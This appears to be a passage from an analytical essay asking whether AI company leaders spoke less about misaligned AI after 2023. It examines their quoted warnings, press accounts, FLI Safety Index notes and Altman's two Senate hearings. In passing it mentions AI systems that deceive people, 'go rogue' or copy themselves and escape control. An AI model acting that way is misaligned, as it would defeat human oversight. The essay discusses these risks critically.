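| July 2017 | Musk, also co-chair of OpenAI | Unclear | Loose tally |
| July 2017 | Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Yes | Denial |
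| January 2019 | Altman, leader of Y Combinator and OpenAI | Yes | Loose tally at most |

These statements show that executives did not invent the extinction warning in 2023 to advertise their chatbots. Altman had made the full argument when he had no AI model to sell.

The surviving quotations don't show how often anyone gave such warnings. Altman's two posts and his conference remark count as three appearances in 2015. If he made a hypothetical ten appearances that year, he mentioned the danger in 30% of them, but if he made sixty, the rate was only 5%. A rate of 30% might be close to his rate in 2023 and 5% far below it, and the same quotations would survive in either case.

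Adding more quotations of the same kind wouldn't help, because people keep the striking remarks. Weinberger openly chose the best lines from an interview. Altman said in that interview that people are "more sensitive to theatrical extreme risk" than to slow, boring risk. He was talking about nuclear power, but the same tendency could explain why journalists still repeat his joke about the end of the world and seldom mention his plan for $100 billion of research.

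2014 and 2015 were also unusual. Bostrom's book had just come out, and Hawking and Bill Gates had joined Musk in voicing concern. VentureBeat introduced Altman's call for regulation as following comments by Musk and Gates, and Dataconomy made the same point more critically in an article titled *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Because 2015 may have been an earlier peak, using it as the baseline before ChatGPT could make 2023 look less exceptional than it was.

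The baseline also depends on whether the count includes statements people made before they led AI laboratories. Before OpenAI's founding in December 2015, Legg was the only person in the strict tally who helped to run an AI company, and he was not its chief. Counting only the serving heads of AI laboratories would exclude both of Altman's blog posts and Musk's remark about summoning the demon. The main evidence left for 2015 would be Hassabis telling the BBC that there were decades to prepare. If the count instead followed the same people through every job, it would keep all of these statements and start from a far more alarming baseline.

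## Whether 2023 was an exceptional year

The best-known AI warnings of 2023 came within about sixteen weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March, and announced a new team to work on misaligned AI on 5 July. Anyone who uses 2023 as the baseline is relying heavily on that period.

### The sequence of events

Executives had started to warn about AI before GPT-4 came out. On 26 January, Bove reported Altman's "lights out" remark. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023) reported more of his unease on 19 February. OpenAI's essay on artificial general intelligence that month, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, acknowledged that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) could do "grievous harm to the world".

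Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) followed on 8 March. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably honest and harmless. It compared the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly tell when a grandmaster has made a bad move. Anthropic thought the consequences could be dire if a system more competent than human experts pursued goals that conflicted with people's interests.

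Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes a question from the letter: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained on 31 March that the letter did not propose halting all AI research. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generator company Stability AI. *FLI open letter*, a forum post about the letter, lists eight major American and British news outlets that covered it.

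Few people from the leading laboratories signed the letter. The Decoder mentions three DeepMind researchers among the signers, but Altman and Hassabis did not sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). On 29 March, *Time* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who wanted AI development shut down.

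In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He was not an executive, so his warnings belong in neither tally, but they gave reporters a good reason to ask executives whether he was right. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met President Biden that month, and Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee.

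On 22 May, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a proposal for controlling systems that might surpass human experts in most fields within ten years. They suggested an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that could audit the most advanced projects and restrict what they release. They justified this by "the possibility of existential risk" and called the safety of superintelligence an open research question. They didn't explain how the catastrophe would happen, so the post belongs in the loose tally.

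### Who signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big laboratories. More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release, and the center verified the signatories by email or personal contact.

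Most of the leading companies had several senior signers. Besides the three chief executives, the Center for AI Safety lists Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Lila Ibrahim and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, also signed. Mostaque had now signed both documents. Musk had signed the March letter but did not sign this one, and neither did anyone at Meta. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon or Hugging Face.

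The center has updated some titles on the published list, so it may not accurately show who led what in May 2023. For example, it describes two signers as co-founders of xAI, which Musk did not announce until July.

Hendrycks kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the risks could all sign it. Meyer thought the lack of detail also suited the executives, since it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. A signature reveals little about how a person talks. Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of the start-up Inflection AI, signed in May and was still calling AI's existential threat a distraction in September. If a count treated his signature as a warning, it would show him talking less about misalignment between those months, although he had been making the same complaint since 2015.

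### What executives started and what they joined

The clearest warning from inside a leading company came after the statement, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and that nobody knew how to stop such a system from "going rogue". They expected existing training methods, which depend on people judging a system's answers, to fail once the system was much smarter than its judges. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it, and gave themselves four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Altman's name was not on the announcement, so it is evidence about OpenAI's leadership but not about him.

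Sorting the year's main statements by who started them gives this picture:

| Date in 2023 | Statement | Who started it? | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Altman's "lights out" remark | An audience member | Loose |
| February | OpenAI's essay on AGI | OpenAI | Strict |
| 8 March | Anthropic's views on safety | Anthropic | Strict |
| 22 March | Pause letter, signed by Musk and Mostaque | Future of Life Institute | Strict, signatures only |
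| 22 May | Proposal by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | OpenAI | Loose |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Loose, signatures only |
| 5 July | Sutskever and Leike's new team | OpenAI | Strict |
| October | Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% | An interviewer | Strict |

Companies started four of the eight warnings in the table, too many to conclude that they warned only when outsiders prompted them. But all four were written documents, while the two spoken warnings were answers to questions. Hassabis started none of the eight, so any claim that he later warned less would rest on a comparison with one signature.

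Besides these famous items, executives made most of their 2023 statements in ordinary interviews, some of them very long. Altman's conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which New Atlas described, lasted two and a half hours. An executive who talks about AI for that long will probably mention its dangers, whereas one who gets four minutes on television may not.

The invitations continued after the summer. On 1 November, Amodei spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit, and Anthropic published the speech as *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On 6 December, his co-founder Jared Kaplan submitted his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) to a US Senate forum. The forum's official title included the phrase "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and Kaplan repeated it in his heading. Politicians were still asking about the worst outcomes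 at the end of the year, although by then the public was looking them up much less.

### Public attention in 2023

The most useful evidence on the public's interest comes from Grunewald's *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December 2023. Grunewald examined whether talk of existential risk had drawn attention away from harms that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions. Using Google search data from January 2022 onwards, he compared interest in various topics before, during and after the spring of 2023.

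Searches about existential risk rose quickly that spring. Grunewald attributes this largely to GPT-4 and then to the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. By December the interest had faded, and he wrote that if any subject had suffered since the spring, it was existential risk itself, "by regressing back to the mean". He gives no figure for the fall in his text. He plotted each topic in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for that topic usually vary, so the chart shows when interest in a topic rose and fell, but not how many people were searching or which topic was more popular.

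The public remained interested in other AI harms after the spring surge. Grunewald compared searches in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge with those in the months after it. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations, those for AI ethics by 1.0 and those for algorithmic bias by 0.5. Among the harms he tested, only autonomous weapons drew fewer searches. An interviewer who followed the public's interests in late 2023 would have had less reason to ask about extinction and more reason to ask about artists' rights.

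Interest in the subject was low before ChatGPT but already growing. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written while the chatbot was still new, estimated that searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years, though the topic was still about as obscure as the colonization of the moon. Comparing 2023 with 2020 would therefore show a bigger increase than comparing it with 2022.

Search data can also jump for no apparent reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google's figures for those two phrases shot up on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and fell back overnight to a trend of steady growth. One reader tentatively attributed this to a European Union consultation. Public interest rarely drops overnight, so a fault in the data seems at least as likely. The 2023 surge is more believable because it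 coincided with events that made news.

These figures are relevant because public interest influences which guests a program books and what its host asks them, but none of the figures measure what executives said.

### Regression to the mean and the choice of starting year

An extreme measurement is usually followed by a less extreme one, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. The student with the best mark in a class probably had some luck as well as ability, and will probably score lower on the next test without that luck. An executive's rate of warnings depends partly on what he believes and partly on the news that year, so the year with the most warnings is likely to be one in which the news encouraged them.

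If an executive's long-run average is stable, a simple formula gives the rate to expect after an unusual year:

expected rate next year = average + r × (this year's rate − average)

Here r is the correlation between one year and the next, and it gives the fraction of a year's deviation from the average that we should expect to remain the following year. Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive warns in 20% of his appearances in an average year, that he reached 40% in 2023, and that r is 0.5. We should expect 30% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. His rate would have dropped by 15 percentage points in two years without any change in his beliefs or his willingness to talk about them.

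The formula would mislead if 2023 had changed him permanently. If something he saw in GPT-4 had frightened him for the long term, his average would have risen, and a fall back to the old level would need some other explanation. To distinguish a lasting change from one exceptional year, a researcher needs to know his earlier average, which takes several years of data from before 2023.

The starting year can even decide whether there was a fall at all. Take this invented series of one executive's yearly rates:

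| Year | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% |
| 2023 | 40% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 15% |

The executive's rate of warnings in 2025 was less than half its 2023 level but 50% above its 2022 level. Journalists could correctly cite these figures to report either that he had nearly stopped warning or that he was warning more than he used to, depending on which year they compared with 2025.

Most people who start from 2023 remember it for the extinction statement and haven't checked whether it was the year with the most warnings. A year remembered for its warnings is likely to rank near the top.

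Starting the comparison in 2022 is also risky. If that year's 10% came from ten appearances, only one contained a warning. Finding a second warning in an overlooked podcast would raise the figure to nearly 20% and turn the rise to 2025 into a fall. Averaging several earlier years for each person would be better, if enough recordings survive. That may work for Altman, but it can't work well for Amodei, who left few public statements from those years, or for Musk as the head of xAI, which has no record before 2023.

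Researchers could also compare 2025 with only the last three months of 2023, after public interest had faded, to remove much of the effect of the spring news. If an executive's rate was still high that autumn and dropped only in 2024, the spring news would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### A burst, or a first good measurement

One reading of 2023 is that events set off a temporary burst of warnings, and that the quieter years that followed were a return to normal. Techdirt's *2023*, an essay on what it calls the year of AI panic, supports this reading by describing how news outlets competed. A *New York Times* story about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot became, according to Kevin Scott, one of the most-read in the paper's history. Other outlets wanted similar stories, and by June the cover of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Goudarzi (2023), covering the extinction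 statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it "yet another warning". In that atmosphere, an executive who said nothing about extinction might have looked careless, and signing a one-sentence statement was easy.

The other reading is that 2023 was the first year many people asked these executives what they feared, and so the first good measurement of their views. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The Center for AI Safety also said it was meant to make the most severe risks easier to discuss. Hendrycks was promoting his own statement, so he had a reason to make the worry seem widespread. But Altman's 2015 blog posts show that at least one signer had held these fears for years. If this reading is right, a fall after 2023 is harder to dismiss, because it would mean that either people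 stopped asking or the executives began to give different answers.

Anthropic's explanation for its March document fits both readings. The company wrote that it had preferred to "show, don't tell", but was now setting out its views because "more people have become aware of AI progress". It held those views before the publicity, which fits the idea of a first measurement. But the publicity prompted it to publish them, so it might well publish fewer such documents once people lost interest.

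The two readings predict different responses from executives who are asked about catastrophe. If 2023 was mainly a first measurement, executives should have been about as likely to give a warning when asked in 2021 as in 2023, and only the number of questions should have grown. If it was a burst, they should have become more likely to warn when asked, and then less likely again as news coverage shifted to other topics. Unprompted warnings would also help distinguish the readings, because a burst should make them more common for a few months, while more questioning alone should not. Private messages from before 2023 could show whether executives already had the fears that Hendrycks described.

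The little evidence available is mixed. When Tyler Cowen gave Altman a chance to discuss the risks of AI in 2019, Altman talked about its benefits, so his franker answers in 2023 were not only due to someone finally asking. This favors the view that 2023 was a temporary burst, at least for him. Amodei gave his estimate of 10 to 25% in October 2023, months after the spring peak, as we would expect if he was reporting a settled view. But an interviewer had asked him for a number. Brookings notes that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris AI summit in 2025, so he was less likely to be asked such a question at an official event that year.

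## What journalists and safety graders observed in 2024 and 2025

By January 2024, a journalist had noted that Altman's warnings had softened, and over the next two years others made the same claim about AI executives in general. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, agreed about Altman but not about most other executives.

### Early reports of a change

In January 2024, Garrison Lovely described in the magazine *Jacobin* how Altman had changed. He compared Altman's "lights out" remark of January 2023 with an interview from that November, just before Altman briefly lost his job at OpenAI. Lovely quotes him as saying in the interview "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" and predicting the best world ever. That counts as a denial, and it came less than six months after Altman signed the extinction statement. Because some of his softening happened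 during 2023, comparing that year's average with 2024's would understate the change.

Lovely had more examples by the end of 2024, including Altman's remarks at a *New York Times* event that December. Altman guessed that artificial general intelligence would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He didn't deny the danger but placed it later, saying that many of the safety concerns he and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment" and that a long period would follow before superintelligence.

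Lovely also saw a change in Amodei. In November 2024, an interviewer asked Amodei for his probability of doom, which he had put at 10 to 25% a year earlier. He gave no number. He said that he had never liked the term, that people should measure risks as they come up, and that the last thing anyone wanted was to slow the economic progress AI was bringing. Lovely thought Amodei was the most sincerely worried executive apart from Musk, so he found it notable that "even he is changing his public emphasis".

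These quotations show that both men gave milder answers on particular occasions, but not how typical those answers were. Lovely wanted to know whether Big Tech had promoted fears of extinction for its own benefit, so he focused on the heads of the largest companies and did not fully survey OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders other writers had covered. His compilation doesn't quote Hassabis.

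A broader account is harder to test. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* describes warnings of catastrophe as "drowned out" by the industry's promise of a prosperous future, but that could happen even if the warnings were as frequent as ever. The catastrophes it lists also include powerful people using AI to oppress others, which is misuse rather than misalignment.

*The Atlantic* made the most sweeping claim in August 2025, when *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* said that executives had moved on from rogue AI to the threat of Chinese AI. The claim is a single sentence that names no executive and gives no date. The article is mainly about campaigners such as Nate Soares, who had become more alarmed. Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from later that year, is also about researchers and advocates. It reports that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 and talk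 of an AI bubble had put them on the defensive, and that White House officials were declaring them wrong. None of this is evidence about what executives said, though a reader could easily conclude that everyone had stopped worrying.

### Six accounts of one hearing

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before Congress for the first time since May 2023. In 2023 he had recommended that a federal agency license powerful AI systems, but now he said that requiring government approval to release them would be "disastrous" for America's lead. At least six publications reported the contrast or used the hearing to illustrate a wider change.

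The same day, Axios (2025) wrote that the tone on Capitol Hill had shifted dramatically toward little or no regulation. The next day, Lima-Strong (2025) described in *Transcript* a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders, and Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* of Altman's "change of heart about regulation". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* called Altman's change a striking reversal. On 30 May, Levy's (2025) *Wired* column, *How the Loudest Voices in AI Went From Regulate Us to Unleash Us*, also contrasted Altman's two visits to Washington.

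All five describe a change of view about regulation, not about misaligned AI. Someone who fears misaligned AI may still oppose a licensing agency, perhaps because he thinks it would be slow or would let a less careful rival get ahead. Altman's position on regulation was also more complicated in 2023 than these comparisons suggest. Lovely cites a May 2023 blog post by Humanloop, a company that makes tools for AI developers, which reported that Altman wanted rules for future models but thought regulating existing ones would be a big mistake. Humanloop later took the post down at OpenAI's request. In November 2023, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary even for "the next couple of generations" of models.

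Tech Brew (2025) came closer to addressing what executives said about danger, reporting on 12 May that governments and the technology industry had "somewhat backed off talk of AI dangers". It linked the change to a new administration opposed to regulation and to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had begun to rival American ones. It also reported that even AI safety groups now tended to argue in terms of national security. These groups may have changed their vocabulary to suit the administration without becoming less afraid, and executives could have done the same.

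The published accounts of a change compare as follows.

| Account | Date | What changed | Does it rely on the May 2025 hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely | January and December 2024 | Talk of extinction by Altman, then Amodei | No |
| OODA Loop | Covers 2024 | Prominence of warnings | No |
| Axios | 8 May 2025 | Views on regulation | Yes |
| Lima-Strong | 9 May 2025 | Views on regulation | Yes |
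| Goldman | 9 May 2025 | Views on regulation | Yes |
| GigaLaw | May 2025 hearing | Views on regulation | Yes |
| Tech Brew | 12 May 2025 | Talk of AI dangers | Yes |
| Levy | 30 May 2025 | Views on regulation | Yes |
| *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* | 21 August 2025 | Talk of rogue AI | No |

Six of the nine accounts rely on one 2025 hearing, and five of those six are about regulation. They confirm one another about what happened that day, but they are evidence about only one appearance by Altman. The other witnesses came from Microsoft and from two companies that supply computing power, AMD and CoreWeave, so the hearing provides no evidence about Amodei, Hassabis or Musk. It may not be a fair test of Altman either, because, as Goldman notes, the senators in 2023 were mainly interested in safety and regulation, whereas the 2025 hearing was about how to stay ahead of China.

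### What the Safety Index graders looked at

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024. Its staff collect evidence about each company, and an outside panel of experts assigns letter grades in six areas. The summer 2025 edition came out on 17 July, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The December edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), covers eight companies and uses 35 indicators.

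One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers what companies and their leaders say in public. The most recent edition (2026) defines it as whether they acknowledge that AI could do catastrophic harm, and whether they raise the subject themselves and discuss it with evidence. The institute considers how often they do so and how specific and prominent their statements are. It counts blog posts, testimony and signed statements, but not technical papers or formal safety frameworks.

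That is much closer to talking about misaligned AI than a view on licensing is, but it is still broader. A warning about mass casualties or the disruption of society counts whatever the cause, so an executive who switched from talking about misaligned AI to talking about bioweapons could look just as forthcoming as before.

The panel gives a single grade for "information sharing", which combines this indicator with nine others, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each one. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grade therefore can't be used to track what executives say. xAI's grade fell from C in December 2025 to D in July 2026, even though Musk had told a jury between those dates that AI "could kill us all". For the first time, xAI had also failed to return the survey.

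The written notes are more useful. In its evidence sheet for December 2025, the Future of Life Institute kept its summer notes and marked most of what was new:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Added by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaders regularly raise extreme risks themselves | Amodei's statement that AI should bring "human progress, not peril" |
| OpenAI | Leaders sometimes discuss extreme risks; Altman has become slightly more optimistic | Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings"; a company post calls the risks potentially catastrophic |
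| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks; Google's do not | A revised safety framework that covers "rogue AI" |
| xAI | Quotations from Musk's earlier warnings | Musk's prediction that AI will be in charge |
| Meta | Leaders rarely address extreme risks | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Leaders do not discuss extreme risks | Researchers and policy staff discuss them more |
| Z.ai | Leaders accept the need to prepare for existential risk | The chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |

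Alibaba Cloud is the eighth company, and the institute found that its leaders rarely discussed the subject.

The December edition also contradicts the idea of a general decline, concluding that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai "have spoken more explicitly about existential risks". The new entries in the table only partly support this. Amodei's phrase about progress and peril is hardly more explicit than a 25% chance of disaster. The entry for Google DeepMind is a safety framework, which the indicator is supposed to exclude. OpenAI's post is much stronger evidence, since it says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But it is a company document, published in early November, just before the institute stopped collecting evidence on the 8th. The same sheet reports that OpenAI's chief executive had toned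 down his own warnings.

The sheet shares some of the problems in the press coverage. Its evidence that Altman had become more optimistic includes the "disastrous" remark from the May 2025 hearing, but that remark was about licensing. For Google DeepMind, it treats Shane Legg's view that AI should be regulated as similar to Hassabis's warnings about danger. It also gives a 2024 date for Hassabis's remark that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, but the link leads to a *Guardian* article from October 2023. The remark therefore belongs to the baseline year and can't show that he kept warning afterwards.

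Agreement between editions adds little evidence, because each one reuses text from the last. The July 2026 edition repeats word for word that Altman's communications had "become slightly more optimistic". This is better treated as one judgment that the institute has not withdrawn than as three separate findings.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. It organized the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI training and the statement that Z.ai's chief executive signed in October 2025. One of the index's 35 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. In its summary of the 2026 edition, the institute describes one aim of the index as "creating reputational pressure" on companies. David Krueger, one of the panel's reviewers, initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

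These interests could bias the notes in either direction. A campaigner may prefer to report that executives are silent because it embarrasses their companies, or that they are still worried because it shows that insiders share the campaigner's fears. The institute reported both silence and continued worry. It also quotes the executives and links to its sources, so readers can check most of its judgments.

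### Who softened and who kept warning

The evidence of a change is strongest for Sam Altman because Lovely and the institute relied on largely different statements. Lovely used interviews from November 2023 and December 2024, and the institute added the 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman predicts that life through the transition will feel "impressive but manageable". But both started from his "lights out" remark, which is dramatic but doesn't specify a cause. The institute also left out the essay's warning about small misalignments. Altman still talked about misalignment in 2025, but with a calmer tone and more emphasis on how well society would cope.

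**Dario Amodei.** Lovely thought Amodei had changed, while the institute thought he had kept warning. Both may be right, because Lovely wrote at the end of 2024, soon after Amodei published his long, hopeful essay. In 2025 Amodei criticized the Paris AI summit for lacking urgency and later gave Axios his 25% estimate, the top of his 2023 range. This looks more like a pause in his warnings than a lasting decline, but there are too few statements to establish either.

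It is less clear how much Amodei said about misaligned AI in 2025. The Future of Life Institute cites two of his statements in support of its favorable note, but his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs concerns neither misalignment nor misuse, and his 2023 testimony about bioweapons concerns misuse. The most relevant quotation refers to "hardcore misuse in AI autonomy" that could threaten millions of lives. If Amodei meant misuse *and* autonomy, the second danger was misalignment. As printed, the phrase could also mean that people would misuse autonomous systems, so a coder would have to check the recording.

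**Demis Hassabis.** Neither the journalists nor the graders found that Hassabis had softened. In a 2025 interview he said he was very worried about AI systems that deceive people and called deception "incredibly dangerous", a warning that belongs in the strict tally. The Future of Life Institute also cites a conversation with Lex Fridman that year in which he said it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. His comparison of AI to nuclear energy, which can do good or be terribly destructive, is weaker evidence because it fits misuse at least as well as misalignment. Since Hassabis made few prominent spoken warnings in 2023, these remarks may be an increase, but nobody has counted the interviews in which he gave no such warning.

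**Elon Musk** kept warning throughout. He told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and in October 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. By November 2025 he was predicting that AI would eventually be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". That last remark is clearly about losing control, though he presented it more as a fact about the future than as something to prevent. He gave no cause for the 2024 estimate, so it belongs in the loose tally.

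**Mark Zuckerberg** had no earlier warnings to tone down, and if anything he took the danger slightly more seriously than before. In April 2024, eight years after his "more hysterical" remark, he said only that nothing the field would be working on in the next year was close to posing an existential risk. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* interprets this as a small step toward taking the possibility seriously. The Future of Life Institute quotes him from a podcast that year as saying that concern about bioweapons made sense and that he lost sleep over an untrustworthy actor having very strong AI. Both worries are about misuse, and he described deception by AI itself as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks".

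**Jensen Huang** told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about AI. But in the same profile, as Lovely notes, he answered an audience member's question about risks by describing a "doomsday" AI that escapes from its computer and starts making its own decisions. He then said that no AI should be able to learn without a person involved. These remarks could count as talk about misalignment. The compilation has nothing from him after 2023, so it gives no basis for saying that he talked about it less.

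Sundar Pichai, who is outside this group, may also have changed how he talks about AI risk. He told CBS in April 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 he said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He was answering a question about downsides in 2023 and speaking at a summit in 2025, so the settings may explain the difference as much as any change in Pichai does.

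The evidence that executives went quiet is therefore mostly about Altman. Amodei sounded more hopeful in late 2024 but was giving stark warnings again within a year, and none of these observers documented Musk or Hassabis talking less about misaligned AI. Altman's change may still explain why so many people noticed a silence. He led the company that made ChatGPT, his 2023 testimony had made him famous, and reporters could easily compare that testimony with his return to the Senate.

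## Comparing the same speaker in similar settings

Most of the evidence that Altman and Amodei softened comes from comparing remarks made in different kinds of settings. Lovely, for instance, compared Altman's answer to an audience member in January 2023 with his remarks in a later interview and then at a newspaper's public event. A speaker may sound gloomier in one setting than in another because of the host, the audience or the time available.

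Matched pairs reduce this problem. A researcher can compare what one executive said in two similar settings, such as two Senate hearings or two essays. Because the speaker is the same, a change in who is speaking cannot explain any difference. The speaker also had roughly the same freedom to choose the subject both times, whereas that freedom differs a great deal between an essay and a hearing.

For each pair, researchers can compare whether the speaker talks about misalignment, how intense that talk is, and what policy the speaker supports.

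The researcher should use a rule to choose the second appearance before reading it. Otherwise, they could easily pair a frightening interview with the most cheerful later one. Altman's two Senate hearings fit such a rule, because the second, in May 2025, was the next time he testified before Congress.

### Altman's testimony in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Justin Hendrix's transcript lists two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neuroscience who often criticizes the AI industry.

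In his opening statement, Altman said that AI "creates serious risks" but described none of them. He proposed that the government consider licensing and testing AI models above a certain level of capability. No senator had mentioned licensing before he did.

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, then quoted Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern about jobs.

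This misread the 2015 post, which was a warning about misaligned AI. Altman didn't correct him. He talked at length about employment, saying that GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones. He asked the senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature", and added that people had a great deal of control over it. He finished by saying that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be" (CNN, 2023).

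Altman might have said no more about his nightmare if Marcus had not brought it up again. After answering Blumenthal's question about jobs, Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman then said his worst fear was that the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He thought this could happen in many ways, and said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

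That answer belongs in the loose tally. It is serious and could well refer to misaligned AI, but Altman didn't name a cause, and he gave the answer only after two prompts.

Altman came closer to talking about loss of control when John Kennedy, a Republican senator, asked for specific rules. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, to kill everyone, which describes misuse or perhaps an accident. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. His example of a standard was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Part of that sentence is garbled in the transcript, but the meaning is clear enough.

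Coders could reasonably disagree about whether this remark belongs in the strict tally. One might include it because a model that copies itself onto outside computers has escaped human control. Another might leave it out because Altman was describing a test and didn't say what would happen if a model failed it.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, gave Altman a third opening by asking whether he supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but he thought the letter was wrong to set a fixed period. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and would need to pause. He said it had not yet seen anything that made it worry about creating something dangerous during training itself. Altman was hinting that AI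 could be dangerous before anyone misuses it, though he was explaining why OpenAI had no reason to stop.

Near the end, Altman also brought up future systems unprompted. Blumenthal had asked whether transparency, accountability and limits on use were good starting principles. Altman agreed and added that the hearing had rightly dealt mostly with current risks, but that people should also discuss how to confront the challenges of more capable systems. He described those systems as "maybe not, not super far" away but didn't say what the challenges were.

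Marcus had pointed out the same gap a few minutes earlier, telling the senators, "We've hardly talked at all about long-term risks." He added that Altman had alluded to them briefly.

The senators' questions largely explain this. They asked about election misinformation, songs in the style of Garth Brooks, payment for local newspapers, privacy, children and whether people could sue AI companies. Hawley listed the dangers he had heard about, which were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections, and then asked whether he had missed anything. His list did not include loss of control. The headline of a press release from his office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentioned election integrity and company liability but not loss of control.

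Altman's most famous testimony of the peak year therefore contained much less talk of misalignment than its reputation suggests. He gave one grave answer without naming a cause, made a disputed remark about self-copying models, and hinted a few times at what might come later. People who remember him warning the Senate about extinction may be thinking of the sentence Blumenthal read aloud, or the statement Altman signed two weeks later.

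### His return in May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening US Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". According to the full transcript, which Lima-Strong introduces, Altman used his opening statement to describe ChatGPT's growth and the need for energy and data centers. He then departed from his script to tell a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. He did not mention any danger from AI.

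Tim Sheehy, the first senator to question the witnesses, brought up rogue AI as a joke. He said that having heard them he would sleep better, "worried about Terminator and Skynet coming after us". He then asked them to say in five words or less what they needed from the government, and nobody returned to the Terminator comment.

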